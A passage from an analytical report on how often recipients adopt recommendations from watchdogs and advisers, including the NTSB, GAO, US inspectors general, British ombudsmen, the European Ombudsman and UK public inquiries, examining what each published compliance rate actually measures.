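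In March 2025, before its final report, the NTSB sent the FAA two urgent recommendations about the separation between helicopters on that route and aircraft using the runway. According to the annual report, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

The NTSB issued the other 50 recommendations on 17 February 2026. It addressed 33 to the FAA, 8 to the Army, 5 to the Pentagon's aviation policy board, 2 to the Transportation Department, 1 to that department's inspector general and 1 to RTCA, a body that writes technical standards (NTSB, 2026).

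The requests differ greatly in the work and money they require. One is for control towers to note in their daily log whenever they combine two controllers' positions, and why. Another is for the FAA to require a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, on existing aircraft that must carry such equipment. Several make sense only if someone else acts first. For example, helicopters cannot carry the version of ACAS X designed for them until RTCA finishes the standard. The number of the 50 requests completed would therefore be a poor measure of how much safer the airspace had become.

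In one of the 50 recommendations, the NTSB asks the FAA to require ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and shows pilots the traffic around them, with an audible alert. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which sends those broadcasts. In its objections to a House bill, the NTSB said it had held this position on ADS-B In since 2008. Homendy (2026) put the price of a portable receiver for small aircraft at a few hundred dollars and noted that American Airlines had fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 of its Airbus A321s.

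The collision prompted Congress to work on new legislation. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, a month before the NTSB finished its investigation. In February 2026 the bill won a majority in the House but fell short of the two-thirds required under the procedure used for the vote, the trade news site AVweb reported. The House had its own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB objected that the version first introduced would carry out only a few of its recommendations, and a board official complained in an NTSB release of efforts to "water-down" them. The House passed the ALERT Act in April, after it had been changed to try to address all 50 recommendations, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

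The two chambers then negotiated for months. In her 27 July 2026 statement on the remaining gaps, Homendy also credited Congress with "historic steps", but she did not give the status of individual recommendations.

On 7 December 2026 the negotiators announced a deal. Aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide, and an expert panel would examine how it manages safety. Military aircraft could no longer switch off their broadcasts on routine or training flights (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The Black Hawk had been on a training flight with its ADS-B Out switched off, and investigators found that the equipment would not have worked even if switched on.

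The deal does not include everything the NTSB asked for. The board wanted ACAS X to be mandatory on new and existing aircraft, but the bill would have the FAA draw up a plan for advancing the technology. Congress had also not yet voted when the negotiators announced the deal, though they expected the bill to pass as part of a year-end package.

If the bill becomes law, the deadline for ADS-B In will fall 23 years after the NTSB first took its position. It is hard to know how many deaths the delay caused. Homendy has said that the 2025 collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In, but the investigators, as Walsh reports it, concluded only that it could have made the crews more aware of each other. If airlines then comply and the board closes the recommendation as acceptable, it will count the same in the statistics as a recommendation to revise a maintenance manual.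 The NTSB deserves some credit, because the bill is based on its recommendations, but its advice was not enough without 67 deaths, repeated lobbying trips by the victims' families and an act of Congress.

### What the other fifth contains

A success rate of about 80% over several decades may be weaker evidence that advice works than it looks. Recipients may be adopting the cheap recommendations and refusing or delaying the most expensive ones, which may also be the ones that would save the most lives.

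Featherston and colleagues searched the letters about aviation recommendations on which the NTSB found the FAA's response unacceptable, and found the word "cost" in 90 cases. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told them that the agency must justify a new rule with a cost-benefit analysis and get the White House budget office to approve it, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. One outstanding recommendation is that the FAA require charter and other on-demand operators to install flight data recorders and monitor the data. The NTSB first made it in 2016 and has repeated it five times. At least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant, died in the accidents that led it to do so.

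The refusals can also cluster around the worst accidents. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the NTSB sent the FAA 25 new recommendations. Homendy said in February 2026 that the board had judged the FAA's response unacceptable on 11 of them, ten closed and one still open. So the FAA had satisfied the board on at most 14, or 56%.

But cost does not explain every refusal. The NTSB recorded six refusals by the FAA in 2025. One of the rejected recommendations asked the FAA only to notify inspectors and their managers about an accident and remind them of existing guidance on airlines in upheaval. The FAA replied that it had already told all its staff about the accident in a daily bulletin, and it considered the matter closed. That bulletin predated the recommendation and did not mention the guidance, and a second notice would have cost almost nothing.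 The FAA seems to have refused because it thought it had done enough, and most of its other refusals that year rested on similar arguments.

The objection also assumes that the FAA was wrong to refuse. The NTSB does not do formal cost-benefit analysis, so some of its recommendations are probably not worth what they would cost, and a regulator that adopted all of them would be making a mistake. For the same reason, nobody can use the board's data to tell whether recipients reject expensive recommendations more often. That would require a cost estimate for every recommendation, including those the FAA adopted without objection.

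The acceptance rate may understate the board's influence in another way. Companies and agencies often fix a problem during the investigation, so the NTSB never needs to recommend a fix. After a ship fire in Newark killed two firefighters in 2023, for example, the port authority changed its rules for loading used cars. The NTSB calls these changes "safety actions" and counted 356 of them in 2025, more than twice the number of new recommendations. Its definition also covers changes made independently of an investigation, so the count is poor evidence of influence. Still, if the easiest fixes tend to happen early, the remaining problems that lead to formal recommendations are harder to fix than the board's findings as a whole, which makes the 82% acceptance rate more impressive.

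## Government auditors and inspectors general in the United States

The NTSB's 82% excludes recommendations that are still open. GAO, Congress's auditor, avoids that problem by publishing the share of each year's recommendations that are adopted within five years, most recently 77%. Inspectors general have no comparable figure, so outsiders have to judge their influence mostly from lists of recommendations that haven't been carried out.

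### GAO's five-year rate

The 77% comes from GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report*, published in January 2026, and covers recommendations from fiscal year 2020. Agencies had until the end of fiscal year 2025, on 30 September 2025, to carry them out. GAO staff must check what an agency reports, for example by reading documents or asking the agency's inspector general, and a senior executive reviews each recommendation that staff mark as implemented. Partial implementation doesn't count. GAO's target of 80% gives it a motive to mark generously, but it has missed that target in each of the past six years.

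This method produces much lower figures than the NTSB's when many cases are still open. GAO reviewed the 1,122 recommendations it had made about the Defense Department from 2014 to 2017, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. Defense had implemented 41%, 53% were open, and GAO had closed the rest as not implemented. Counting only closed cases, as the NTSB does, would have given a rate of 87% (41 ÷ 47).

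GAO waits because agencies often need years to change a system or a rule. Until 2024 it waited four years. It added a fifth after finding that agencies kept working on old recommendations, and that on average the share implemented rose from 70% after four years to 74% after five. The change makes the published series easy to misread:

| Fiscal year reported | Recommendations made in | Years allowed | Implemented |
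|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations, measured a year apart, so the rise between them doesn't show that agencies recovered from a bad year in 2024. Agencies took five years to implement as much of the 2020 batch as they had implemented of the 2016 and 2018 batches in four. The pandemic is one possible reason, but GAO refers only to the time that implementation takes "in the current environment".

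Any fixed window also misses late adoptions. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Education Department set minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, because people on the West Coast had trouble getting through. The department did so in October 2024. GAO now lists the recommendation among its successes, but it would have counted as a failure when GAO measured the 2016 batch.

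Congress adopts GAO's suggestions less readily than agencies adopt its recommendations. Since 2011, GAO has made 142 suggestions to Congress and 1,907 recommendations to agencies about duplicated programmes and ways to save money. According to GAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), 83 of the suggestions to Congress and 506 of the recommendations to agencies were still open in March 2025. So Congress had fully addressed about 42% and the agencies about 73%. Both figures slightly understate eventual adoption, because they include advice that GAO had only just issued.

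### Departments and their priority lists

Rates for individual departments vary widely around the government-wide rate. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a series of letters to the heads of departments, gives five-year rates of 67% for Defense, 73% for Energy and 88% for Veterans Affairs. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports a rate of 86% for Homeland Security.

Energy's rate has risen 15 points from 58% in November 2023, the figure in GAO's letter to the department the following summer. GAO was then allowing four years instead of five, but the extra year adds only about 4 points on average. Defense's rate fell from 69% in the same year's letters to 67%, even with the extra year. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, once told Federal News Network that Defense struggles partly because its problems often require several parts of a very large organisation to work together.

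The main purpose of the letters is to press for a short list of priority recommendations. GAO gives a recommendation this status if it could, for example, save a lot of money or fix serious mismanagement, and GAO has been sending such letters since 2015. Departments finish few of these items between one letter and the next:

| Department | Five-year rate, all recommendations | All open recommendations, 2026 | Priority items in the 2025 letter | Of these, implemented by the 2026 letter |
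|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | 217 | 29 | 2 |
| Homeland Security | 86% | 507 | 39 | 5 |
| Energy | 73% | 270 | 30 | 5 |
| Defense | 67% | 1,567 | 79 | 17 |

The intervals between GAO's letters vary. Energy completed its five priority items in just under 15 months. The Treasury completed 4 of 32 in about ten months, and the State Department completed 6 of 13 in about seventeen, according to GAO's summaries of its letters to them. Together the six departments implemented 39 of 222 priority items, or 18%. NASA, whose five-year rate is 72%, implemented none between the previous August and GAO's 2026 letter, which NASA Watch quoted.

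Veterans Affairs implemented 88% of its recommendations within five years but only 2 of 29 priority items within one year, and the two figures are not directly comparable. The five-year rate covers everything GAO asked for in 2020, including simple requests that the department may have dealt with in months. The priority list contains only items that were still open when GAO wrote the letter. One of them is an independent estimate of the full cost of replacing the department's electronic health records system, a project that has gone on for years.

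GAO's own averages suggest what pace to expect. Of every 100 recommendations, about 30 are left after four years, and agencies implement 4 of those 30 in the fifth year, which is 13%. The 18% for priority items, over a period that was mostly a little longer than a year, is about the same. So priority items seem to move about as fast as other old recommendations. (The comparison is rough, because some of the 30 are already closed and some priority items are fairly new.)

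The evidence is mixed on whether agencies put off the most important recommendations. In the Defense review that FEDweek reported, the department had implemented 26% of the 68 priority recommendations, compared with 41% of all 1,122. This is some evidence that important changes take longer, but GAO can choose its priorities after seeing which recommendations are stuck, so those that Defense implemented quickly would never have needed the label. The evidence from cybersecurity, one of GAO's main concerns, points the other way. GAO (2026) reported that agencies had implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 recommendations it had made on the subject since 2010, though they had up to fifteen years to do so.

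The length of a GAO priority list is a poor measure of an agency's progress. The Department of Defense's list shrank from 79 recommendations to 53, but the department had implemented only 17. GAO removed the priority label from another 16 and added 7 new recommendations.

### What inspectors general publish

There seems to be no government-wide figure for how often agencies carry out inspectors general's recommendations. The inspectors general's joint council, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), adds up the results of more than 70 offices each year. The statistics in its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal year 2025 include 1,999 reports, 3,957 successful prosecutions and $45 billion in potential savings from audit recommendations, but not the number of recommendations that agencies carried out.

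The $45 billion is the value of what the inspectors general recommended or questioned, whether or not agencies acted on it. CIGIE nonetheless uses it to calculate a return of about $17 for every dollar spent on inspectors general. GAO's equivalent figure, $62.7 billion for the same year, is better evidence of influence. GAO counts a saving only when Congress or an agency has acted, and its staff must document a causal link to GAO's work, although they have an interest in finding one.

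Rates for individual offices are hard to find, and the clearest example is old. The special inspector general for the bank bailout after the 2008 financial crisis said that fewer than 25% of its recommendations had been fully implemented, according to *Watchdogs Need to Bark About Their Recommendations*, from the non-profit watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That figure excludes partial adoption and doesn't use a fixed period for implementation, so it isn't comparable to GAO's 77%.

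The inspectors general publish their backlog, which in mid-2026 was 12,413 open recommendations across the federal government, about 2,000 of them open for more than five years. But a backlog is weak evidence about adoption unless one also knows how many recommendations the auditors issued. For example, if one inspector general issues 1,000 recommendations a year and the agency implements each after exactly a year, about 1,000 are open at any time. If another issues 50 a year and the agency ignores them all, 500 are open after a decade. The first has the larger backlog, although its adoption rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

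The Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, publishes enough detail to show how this works in practice. On 30 September 2025 it had 767 recommendations that had been open for more than a year, 324 from GAO and 443 from its inspector general. The oldest dated from July 2002, and about 40% were more than five years old. During the year 191 recommendations passed the one-year mark and joined the list, while the department closed 188. If the list stays about the same length, dividing 767 by 191 gives the average time an item spends on it, which is four years on top of the first. (The department's figures don't quite reconcile. It started the year with 782, and adding 191 and subtracting 188 gives 785.)

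HHS also reported that the auditors closed 26 recommendations it had not implemented, either because it disagreed with them or because they were out of date. If those 26 are among the 188, HHS implemented 86% of the old items that were closed (162 of 188). If they are separate, it implemented 88% (188 of 214). HHS can therefore have hundreds of old items open and still have a closed-case rate above the NTSB's 82%. Neither figure measures the share of all recommendations that HHS eventually adopts.

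A recommendation can also remain "open" after the agency has acted on it. In its *Response to Request on Open Recommendations*, the Transportation Department's inspector general counted recommendations as open if the agency had agreed but not finished the work, had finished but not sent the paperwork, or had refused. At HHS, 34% of the 767 open recommendations were awaiting a decision from the auditors. HHS had refused some of these, but it says that in many cases it has done the work and the auditors should close the file. Without independent checks on each item, it is impossible to tell how much of the backlog is unfinished work and how much is disagreement about what counts as finished.

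### Concurrence, reports and lists

An audit report normally records whether the agency concurs with each recommendation, in whole or in part. The auditor and the agency must then agree on what the agency will do. In one 2025 case, the Agriculture Department's inspector general found $548 million in unsupported costs in a relief programme for farm and food workers and made four recommendations. According to CIGIE, the inspector general and the department had reached a formal decision on two of them.

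Auditors call a recommendation "resolved" once they and the agency have agreed on the action, even if the agency has not started it. Most of the open recommendations at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are ones it has agreed to carry out. EPA OIG's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025) lists 78 resolved recommendations that were still open at the end of May 2025, some of them from fiscal year 2008, and 15 from the previous three years that were unresolved.

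If the agency doesn't follow through, the inspector general has two main ways to make that public. The older is the half-yearly report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that some inspectors general gave much more specific information in these reports than others. It also described a 2018 bill that would have required each report to state the total number of open recommendations. HHS notes that its inspector general no longer lists historical unimplemented recommendations in the half-yearly report, so the department has to check its list against the office's internal tracker.

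The newer route is the Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act, or GAO-IG Act, which became law in 2019. It requires each agency to send Congress a list of its old unimplemented recommendations along with its annual budget request. The agency must explain why it rejected any recommendation, and give a timetable for each one it has decided to adopt that has clear budget implications. The list is meant to show members of Congress what an agency has left undone while they are deciding how much money to give it.

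GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) examined the lists from 24 large agencies. Compliance was decent but incomplete. Twenty agencies included the status of each open recommendation, and 16 of those also published on time and sent copies to GAO and their inspector general. Some agencies wrote only "open" or "in progress" as the status of an item. One left out everything issued after January 2021, although the lists accompanied the budget for fiscal year 2024. POGO reported in *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* that the Agriculture Department filed 75 pages without detailing how it was implementing the recommendations it accepted or why it rejected others.

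Agencies that report well on recommendations do not seem to implement more of them. Veterans Affairs was one of the four agencies that left out the required status information, yet its five-year implementation rate is 88%. Defense met all the requirements GAO checked, but its rate is 67%. GAO praised HHS for its clear summaries and searchable spreadsheet, but HHS has a backlog of 767 old items. These are only three departments, and a large backlog may be a reason to build a good tracking system.

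The government-wide rate has not risen since the act either. After four years, agencies had implemented 77% of GAO's 2016 recommendations but only 70% of its 2020 ones, all of which GAO issued after the act became law. This is only weak evidence that the act failed, since the pandemic came at the same time and the rate might have fallen further without the act. But these figures give little support to the idea that publishing a list of neglected recommendations is enough to get them implemented.

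In its priority letters, GAO reminds Congress that it can hold hearings, withhold money or write recommendations into law. In 2025, Congress put several measures based on GAO's work into the tax and spending act known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One turned a GAO recommendation into a legal requirement for the government's personnel office to check whether family members on federal employees' health plans are eligible. The Congressional Budget Office expects this to save about $2 billion over ten years.

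### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Defense, HHS and Veterans Affairs. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. The White House gave neither. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the president had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

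The dismissals could weaken follow-up. An acting inspector general may be less willing to press a department head over an old recommendation, and the department may expect less trouble if it ignores one. There is little evidence so far on whether either has happened. Inspectors general issued 1,999 reports in fiscal year 2025, only 2% fewer than the 2,042 issued the year before, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President* (2025). But the number of reports measures output rather than follow-up, and nearly four months of fiscal year 2025 had passed before the dismissals. Many of the later reports must also have come from audits already under way.

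HHS is a slightly better test because it lost its inspector general and publishes figures on follow-up. Its list of old recommendations shrank from 782 to 767 over the year, so there was no sudden collapse in follow-up. But 324 of the 767 came from GAO, which the dismissals did not affect, and any recommendations the inspector general's office made after the dismissals were too new to be on the list.

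The best evidence would be a rate like GAO's, calculated for inspectors general before and after January 2025. Nobody appears to be compiling one, and a five-year window would delay the result for fiscal year 2025 recommendations until late 2030. Even then, the rate might rise only because inspectors general who feared dismissal had asked for less.

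## Ombudsmen in Britain and the European Union

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) almost never records a British public body as refusing its recommendations. In the year to March 2025, it closed 1,156 recommendations because the recipient had complied and 3 because it had not, according to *The Ombudsman's Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025). The compliance rate among these closed recommendations was 99.7%, far above the NTSB's 82%. But in the same year, the government refused to compensate women whom it had been slow to tell about a rise in their pension age. Ministers have since said that a flat-rate scheme would cost up to £10.3 billion.

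### What the 99% counts

Very few complaints lead to a recommendation. PHSO made 37,454 decisions on complaints that year. In about two-thirds of them, it told people they had come too soon and should go back to the organisation or their MP. It decided 9,085 complaints after an investigation and made recommendations in 545 cases, or 1.5% of all decisions. In another 492 cases, it found failings that the organisation had already put right.

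The 545 cases produced 1,274 recommendations:

| What PHSO asked for | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An apology | 436 | 34% |
| A service improvement | 353 | 28% |
| A payment | 336 | 26% |
| Another action to put things right | 149 | 12% |

The payments totalled £426,212, or about £1,270 each. In one typical case, a Manchester hospital had not warned a patient about the possible extreme side effects of steroids, and he developed psychosis. PHSO recommended that the hospital trust apologise, pay him £700 and write an action plan. A trust has little reason to refuse to pay £700, particularly if MPs might then ask it to explain the refusal.

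Service improvements matter more, but it is harder to tell whether they worked. PHSO often asks for an action plan, and an organisation can produce a good plan without treating the next patient any better. In 2021 PHSO published a report on failings in medical imaging, such as missed abnormalities and late scan results. PHSO has since fully or partly upheld 45 more complaints about similar failings. These complaints show that a problem can persist across a health service whose organisations nearly always comply, though they don't show that any particular hospital broke a promise.

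PHSO also tries to get the organisation's agreement before it issues a final decision, and says this is why it is confident that recipients will comply. So the 99.7% largely measures whether organisations do what they have already agreed to. That is still useful to know, because agreement doesn't guarantee action. The US Environmental Protection Agency has left some recommendations unfinished for well over a decade after agreeing to them. But the rate leaves out anything PHSO dropped or softened to get agreement.

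Other British ombudsmen also publish compliance rates, though not always on the same basis. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman reported 99% compliance for adult social care in 2024–25, according to a release carried by WiredGov (2025). The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives a rate of 69%, but this is the share of recommendations due during the year that bodies complied with "in line with the target set". If the target is a deadline, as seems likely, a Welsh council that apologises a month late counts as a failure, so the lower figure is not evidence that councils there refuse recommendations more often.

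### A concession to the Charity Commission

An ombudsman may make concessions to get agreement, as in a recent dispute between the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. In March 2024, PHSO found that the commission had mishandled safeguarding concerns from two people. One of them, Damian Murray, had reported that a religious charity had concealed the sexual abuse of pupils. In both cases, the commission could not show how it had assessed the risks before closing its file.

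PHSO at first wanted someone outside the commission to review its handling of Murray's case. After a confidential mediation, PHSO accepted a reviewer from the commission's staff. The reviewer finished in November 2024 and sent each complainant a ten-page report, but not the decision log or the detailed analysis behind it. PHSO concluded that the reviews had not remedied the injustice, because the complainants still did not know how the commission had weighed the risks.

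PHSO then decided to lay special reports before Parliament, the strongest step open to it. It has done so only about a dozen times in the past decade, according to *Letter from Karl Banister, Deputy PHSO Ombudsman on the Special Reports* (2026), a summary on the parliamentary monitoring site Beyond the Vote. The commission challenged the decision in the High Court. It argued it had agreed only to carry out reviews, so PHSO could check whether they had taken place but not their quality.

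The judge rejected this argument as "plainly wrong". Fordham (2026) wrote in *Charity Commission for England and Wales v Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* that the reviews were meant to remedy an injustice, so PHSO had to be able to judge whether they had. He refused to let the claim proceed, partly for that reason and partly because the House of Commons had by then demanded the reports itself. The commission has since agreed to appoint an independent reviewer.

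The deputy ombudsman, Karl Banister, told MPs that with hindsight he would not have made the concession, because PHSO had ended up with what it first recommended (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's investigations into the Charity Commission*, 2026). The complainants had waited about two years longer for that outcome. If PHSO had accepted the Charity Commission's reading of the agreement, it would have recorded both reviews as compliance.

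PHSO can also be lenient. Banister described a health trust that had agreed to pay £100,000 over a patient's continuing care but could not reconstruct exactly what should have happened in the case. He thought the trust had not fully complied but had done everything it reasonably could, so he decided not to report it to Parliament.

### The delayed pension letters

Until 2010, women in Britain could draw the state pension at 60 and men at 65. A 1995 act provided for women's pension age to rise gradually to 65 from April 2010. A 2011 act sped this up and raised the age to 66 for everyone by October 2020. Many women born in the 1950s complained that the Department for Work and Pensions had not given them proper notice. PHSO began investigating in 2018. It could examine how the department had communicated the change, but not whether the change was fair.

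*Government's new decision* (UK Government, 2026) sets out PHSO's findings. The department's leaflets and publicity campaigns met the expected standard until 2004. In August 2005, however, the department took too little account of research on the need for information tailored to individuals. A November 2006 proposal within the department to write directly to the women affected made no progress until December 2007. The first letters went out in April 2009. PHSO concluded that they should have started 28 months earlier, in December 2006.

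PHSO examined six sample complainants. It found no direct financial loss, because any loss depended on what each woman would have done if she had known sooner. But it found that, because of the delay, the women had lost opportunities to make informed decisions and felt less in control of their finances. In its final report, in March 2024, PHSO put the appropriate compensation for each of the six at £1,000 to £2,950. It also recommended a remedy for other women who had suffered injustice because of the delay. It accepted that not every woman born in the 1950s had suffered injustice, since some already knew their pension age and others could not have changed their plans.

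In December 2024 the government accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay compensation. Opponents of the decision went to court in March 2025. During the case, it emerged that officials had not shown a 2007 study to the minister who made the decision. In November 2025 the new Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, promised to make the decision again. On 29 January 2026 he repeated the apology and again refused compensation.

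The government ended up using the 2007 study to support the refusal. The study evaluated unrequested pension forecasts that the department had sent to 16 million people. It found that 59% of women in their fifties had read at least some of the mailing, compared with 30% of people in their forties. The women in the dispute were then in their mid-forties to mid-fifties, so the government took the midpoint of the two figures, about 45%, and inferred that most of them would not have read and remembered an earlier letter. The study also found that people who knew little about pensions were the least likely to read the forecasts.

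The government argued that it could not now establish which women had been unaware of the change and would have acted on a letter. McFadden told MPs in *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's (PHSO) Investigation* that paying everyone a flat rate would cost up to £10.3 billion and give most of the money to women who had known the age was rising.

This is a reasonable argument against a flat-rate scheme, but a weaker one against paying anyone. If 45% of the women would have read a letter, some of them probably lost a chance to plan, and the government's reason for not paying them is mainly that it can't identify them. That reason does not apply to the six sample complainants, whose circumstances PHSO had already investigated. Paying all six the maximum would have cost £17,700. The government refused because it considered it inappropriate to pay them when it was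 not paying anyone else.

Paula Sussex, the ombudsman since 2025, wrote to the chair of the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee on 13 February 2026. She welcomed the government's apology and its acceptance of maladministration, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). But she objected to its refusal of a remedy, its description of her office's findings about the letters, and its failure to engage with the office before the announcement. She acknowledged that she could not compel the government to act and left Parliament to decide whether the government had done enough.

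The government has been slow to act even on the part it accepted, an action plan for communicating future pension changes. McFadden said in January that work on the plan would resume after a pause for the new decision, but in March Sussex told the committee that work had not yet started. Her chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, said in the same session that disputes like this were outliers and that compliance across all cases was over 99%, according to the transcript published by Beyond the Vote. By June she reported significant engagement with the government on the plan. Nothing had changed on compensation by October, when a minister answered a question in UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) by referring back to the January decision.

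Hilsenrath's figure is right, but it gives a refusal affecting a large part of a generation about the same weight as a refusal to apologise to one patient. It is unclear whether the pension case is among the three failures PHSO recorded for 2024–25. PHSO's other published totals for recommended payments between April 2020 and March 2025 add up to about £1.9 million. The government's estimate for the flat-rate scheme is more than 5,000 times that, so a rate weighted by money would be close to zero. This comparison is too harsh, because PHSO never said that every woman should be paid, but even a scheme at a hundredth of the estimated cost would have been more than 50 times the other payments combined.

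PHSO's compliance totals give only the number of recommendations that recipients did not carry out, without their content or likely cost. The totals therefore cannot show whether other expensive recommendations also went unimplemented. In August 2026, a Conservative MP asked the Cabinet Office for a list of recommendations for redress rejected over the previous three years (Lewis, 2026, *Rejection of PHSO Recommendations*).

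### Rejecting a finding and rejecting a recommendation

English law makes it harder for a minister to reject an ombudsman's finding than to reject a recommendation. The leading case is Bradley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions. Between 1996 and 2004, official leaflets encouraged people to stay in company pension schemes. Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* recounts that the leaflets did not warn members they could lose their pensions if a scheme closed without enough money. In March 2006 the ombudsman found maladministration, and the minister rejected the finding the next day.

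The ombudsman argued in court that ministers must treat such findings as correct unless a judge overturns them. The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2008, but said a minister needs "cogent" reasons to reject a finding. Preferring another view is not enough, even if that view is reasonable, because Parliament gave the job of finding maladministration to the ombudsman. The court held that this minister's rejection of the maladministration finding was irrational, the New Law Journal reported.

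The court treated recommendations differently from findings, saying that a minister who refuses a remedy must justify the refusal "in the parliamentary arena", according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*. The High Court confirmed the distinction the next year in *Equitable Members Action Group, Regina (On the Application of) v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009), a dispute over compensation for customers of the insurer Equitable Life. It held that the Bradley test applies directly only to findings, not to the rejection of a recommended compensation scheme.

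In the women's pension case, the government accepted the finding of maladministration, disputed PHSO's approach to injustice, and refused the remedy. Only its position on injustice would clearly have to pass the Bradley test. The government also said it had other grounds for its decision, which would presumably help the refusal survive if a court found its reasons on injustice inadequate.

Judges can still intervene when a minister refuses a remedy, on ordinary grounds such as ignoring relevant evidence. But the minister usually just has to decide again, which may achieve little. In the 2025 challenge, the campaigners got a new decision without a final ruling, and it was the same as the old one. The law may even encourage departments to accept an unwelcome finding and refuse the remedy, since refusing a remedy is easier to defend in court than rejecting a finding.

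### The European Ombudsman's three kinds of proposal

The European Ombudsman has no binding powers either, but publishes more detail about what EU institutions accept. According to its annual report for 2025, institutions accepted 89% of its proposals for a solution and 78% of its suggestions for improvement in cases closed in 2024. The report uses 2024 cases for these figures because institutions have up to six months to reply to a suggestion.

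During an inquiry, the ombudsman can propose a solution to settle a particular complaint quickly. For example, the ombudsman might propose that an agency release a document it has withheld. A suggestion is a request for a more general improvement, usually made in the decision that closes the case. A formal recommendation follows a finding of maladministration. If the institution rejects the recommendation, the ombudsman can confirm the finding and, in cases of wider public interest, send a special report to the European Parliament.

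The latest separate rate for formal recommendations appears to be the one in the European Ombudsman's *Putting it Right?* (2020), which covers cases closed in 2019:

| Proposal | Accepted, cases closed in 2019 | Accepted, cases closed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 6 of 10 (60%) | 89% |
| Suggestions | 77 of 83 (93%) | 78% |
| Formal recommendations | 10 of 25 (40%) | Below 72% |
| All proposals | 93 of 118 (79%) | 72% |

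The last column gives no exact figure for recommendations, but their rate must have been below the overall 72%, because the other two rates were above it. If the mix of proposals had been the same as in 2019, the rate for recommendations would have been about 45%. This is only a rough estimate, because the office now uses solutions more.

The European Commission, which receives most of the proposals, accepted only 3 of 13 formal recommendations in 2019. The ombudsman explained that positions may have hardened by the time an inquiry reaches that stage. Institutions also settled 178 cases that year before the ombudsman proposed anything. Counting each as one accepted proposal would raise the overall acceptance rate from 79% to 92%.

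PHSO tries to secure agreement before it makes a recommendation, while the European Ombudsman's formal recommendations tend to concern disputes that easier methods have failed to settle. The gap between PHSO's rate of 99.7% and the European Ombudsman's 40% is therefore poor evidence that British bodies are more than twice as willing to take advice as EU institutions.

The European figures count satisfactory replies, so they measure acceptance, not implementation. An institution may also refuse at first and act later. The Commission rejected a recommendation to create a specific procedure for appointing its most senior civil servant, then introduced one towards the end of 2019, with a published vacancy and a timetable.

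The Commission has been less willing to follow recommendations on dangerous chemicals. Companies must apply for authorisation to use certain substances, and in 2024 the ombudsman found that the Commission's delays in preparing draft decisions were maladministration. She recommended that the Commission review its internal procedures and promptly dismiss applications that lacked enough information, so that those companies could no longer use the substances in the EU. The Commission did not address the first recommendation in its reply and did not accept the second. Her successor, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry in 2025, concluding that the Commission had failed to deal with the delays and again urging it to act.

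## Public inquiries and coroners, where follow-up is weak

The advisers described so far can publish adoption rates because they track what happens to their recommendations, but many advisers don't. A British public inquiry dissolves once it has reported, and coroners in England and Wales send hundreds of warnings a year that nobody systematically follows up. The evidence on both is patchy, but it suggests that recipients act on their advice much less often than other bodies' published rates would imply.

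### Inquiries that end when they report

A minister sets up a public inquiry after a disaster or scandal. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, it can compel people to give evidence. In 2024, 18 public inquiries were under way. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) puts the direct public cost of live inquiries at more than £130 million in 2023–24. Statutory inquiries that had finished in the previous five years took nearly five years on average.

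The Act gives an inquiry no power over what happens to its recommendations. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded* points out that the government does not have to respond to them, explain why it rejects any, or even acknowledge the findings. Some chairs have tried to arrange their own follow-up. Alexis Jay, who chaired the inquiry into child sexual abuse, wanted a group with the Home Office to monitor her recommendations but could not set one up, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* explains that the inquiry asks institutions to publish their plans within six months and writes to those that don't. It can only do this while the inquiry exists.

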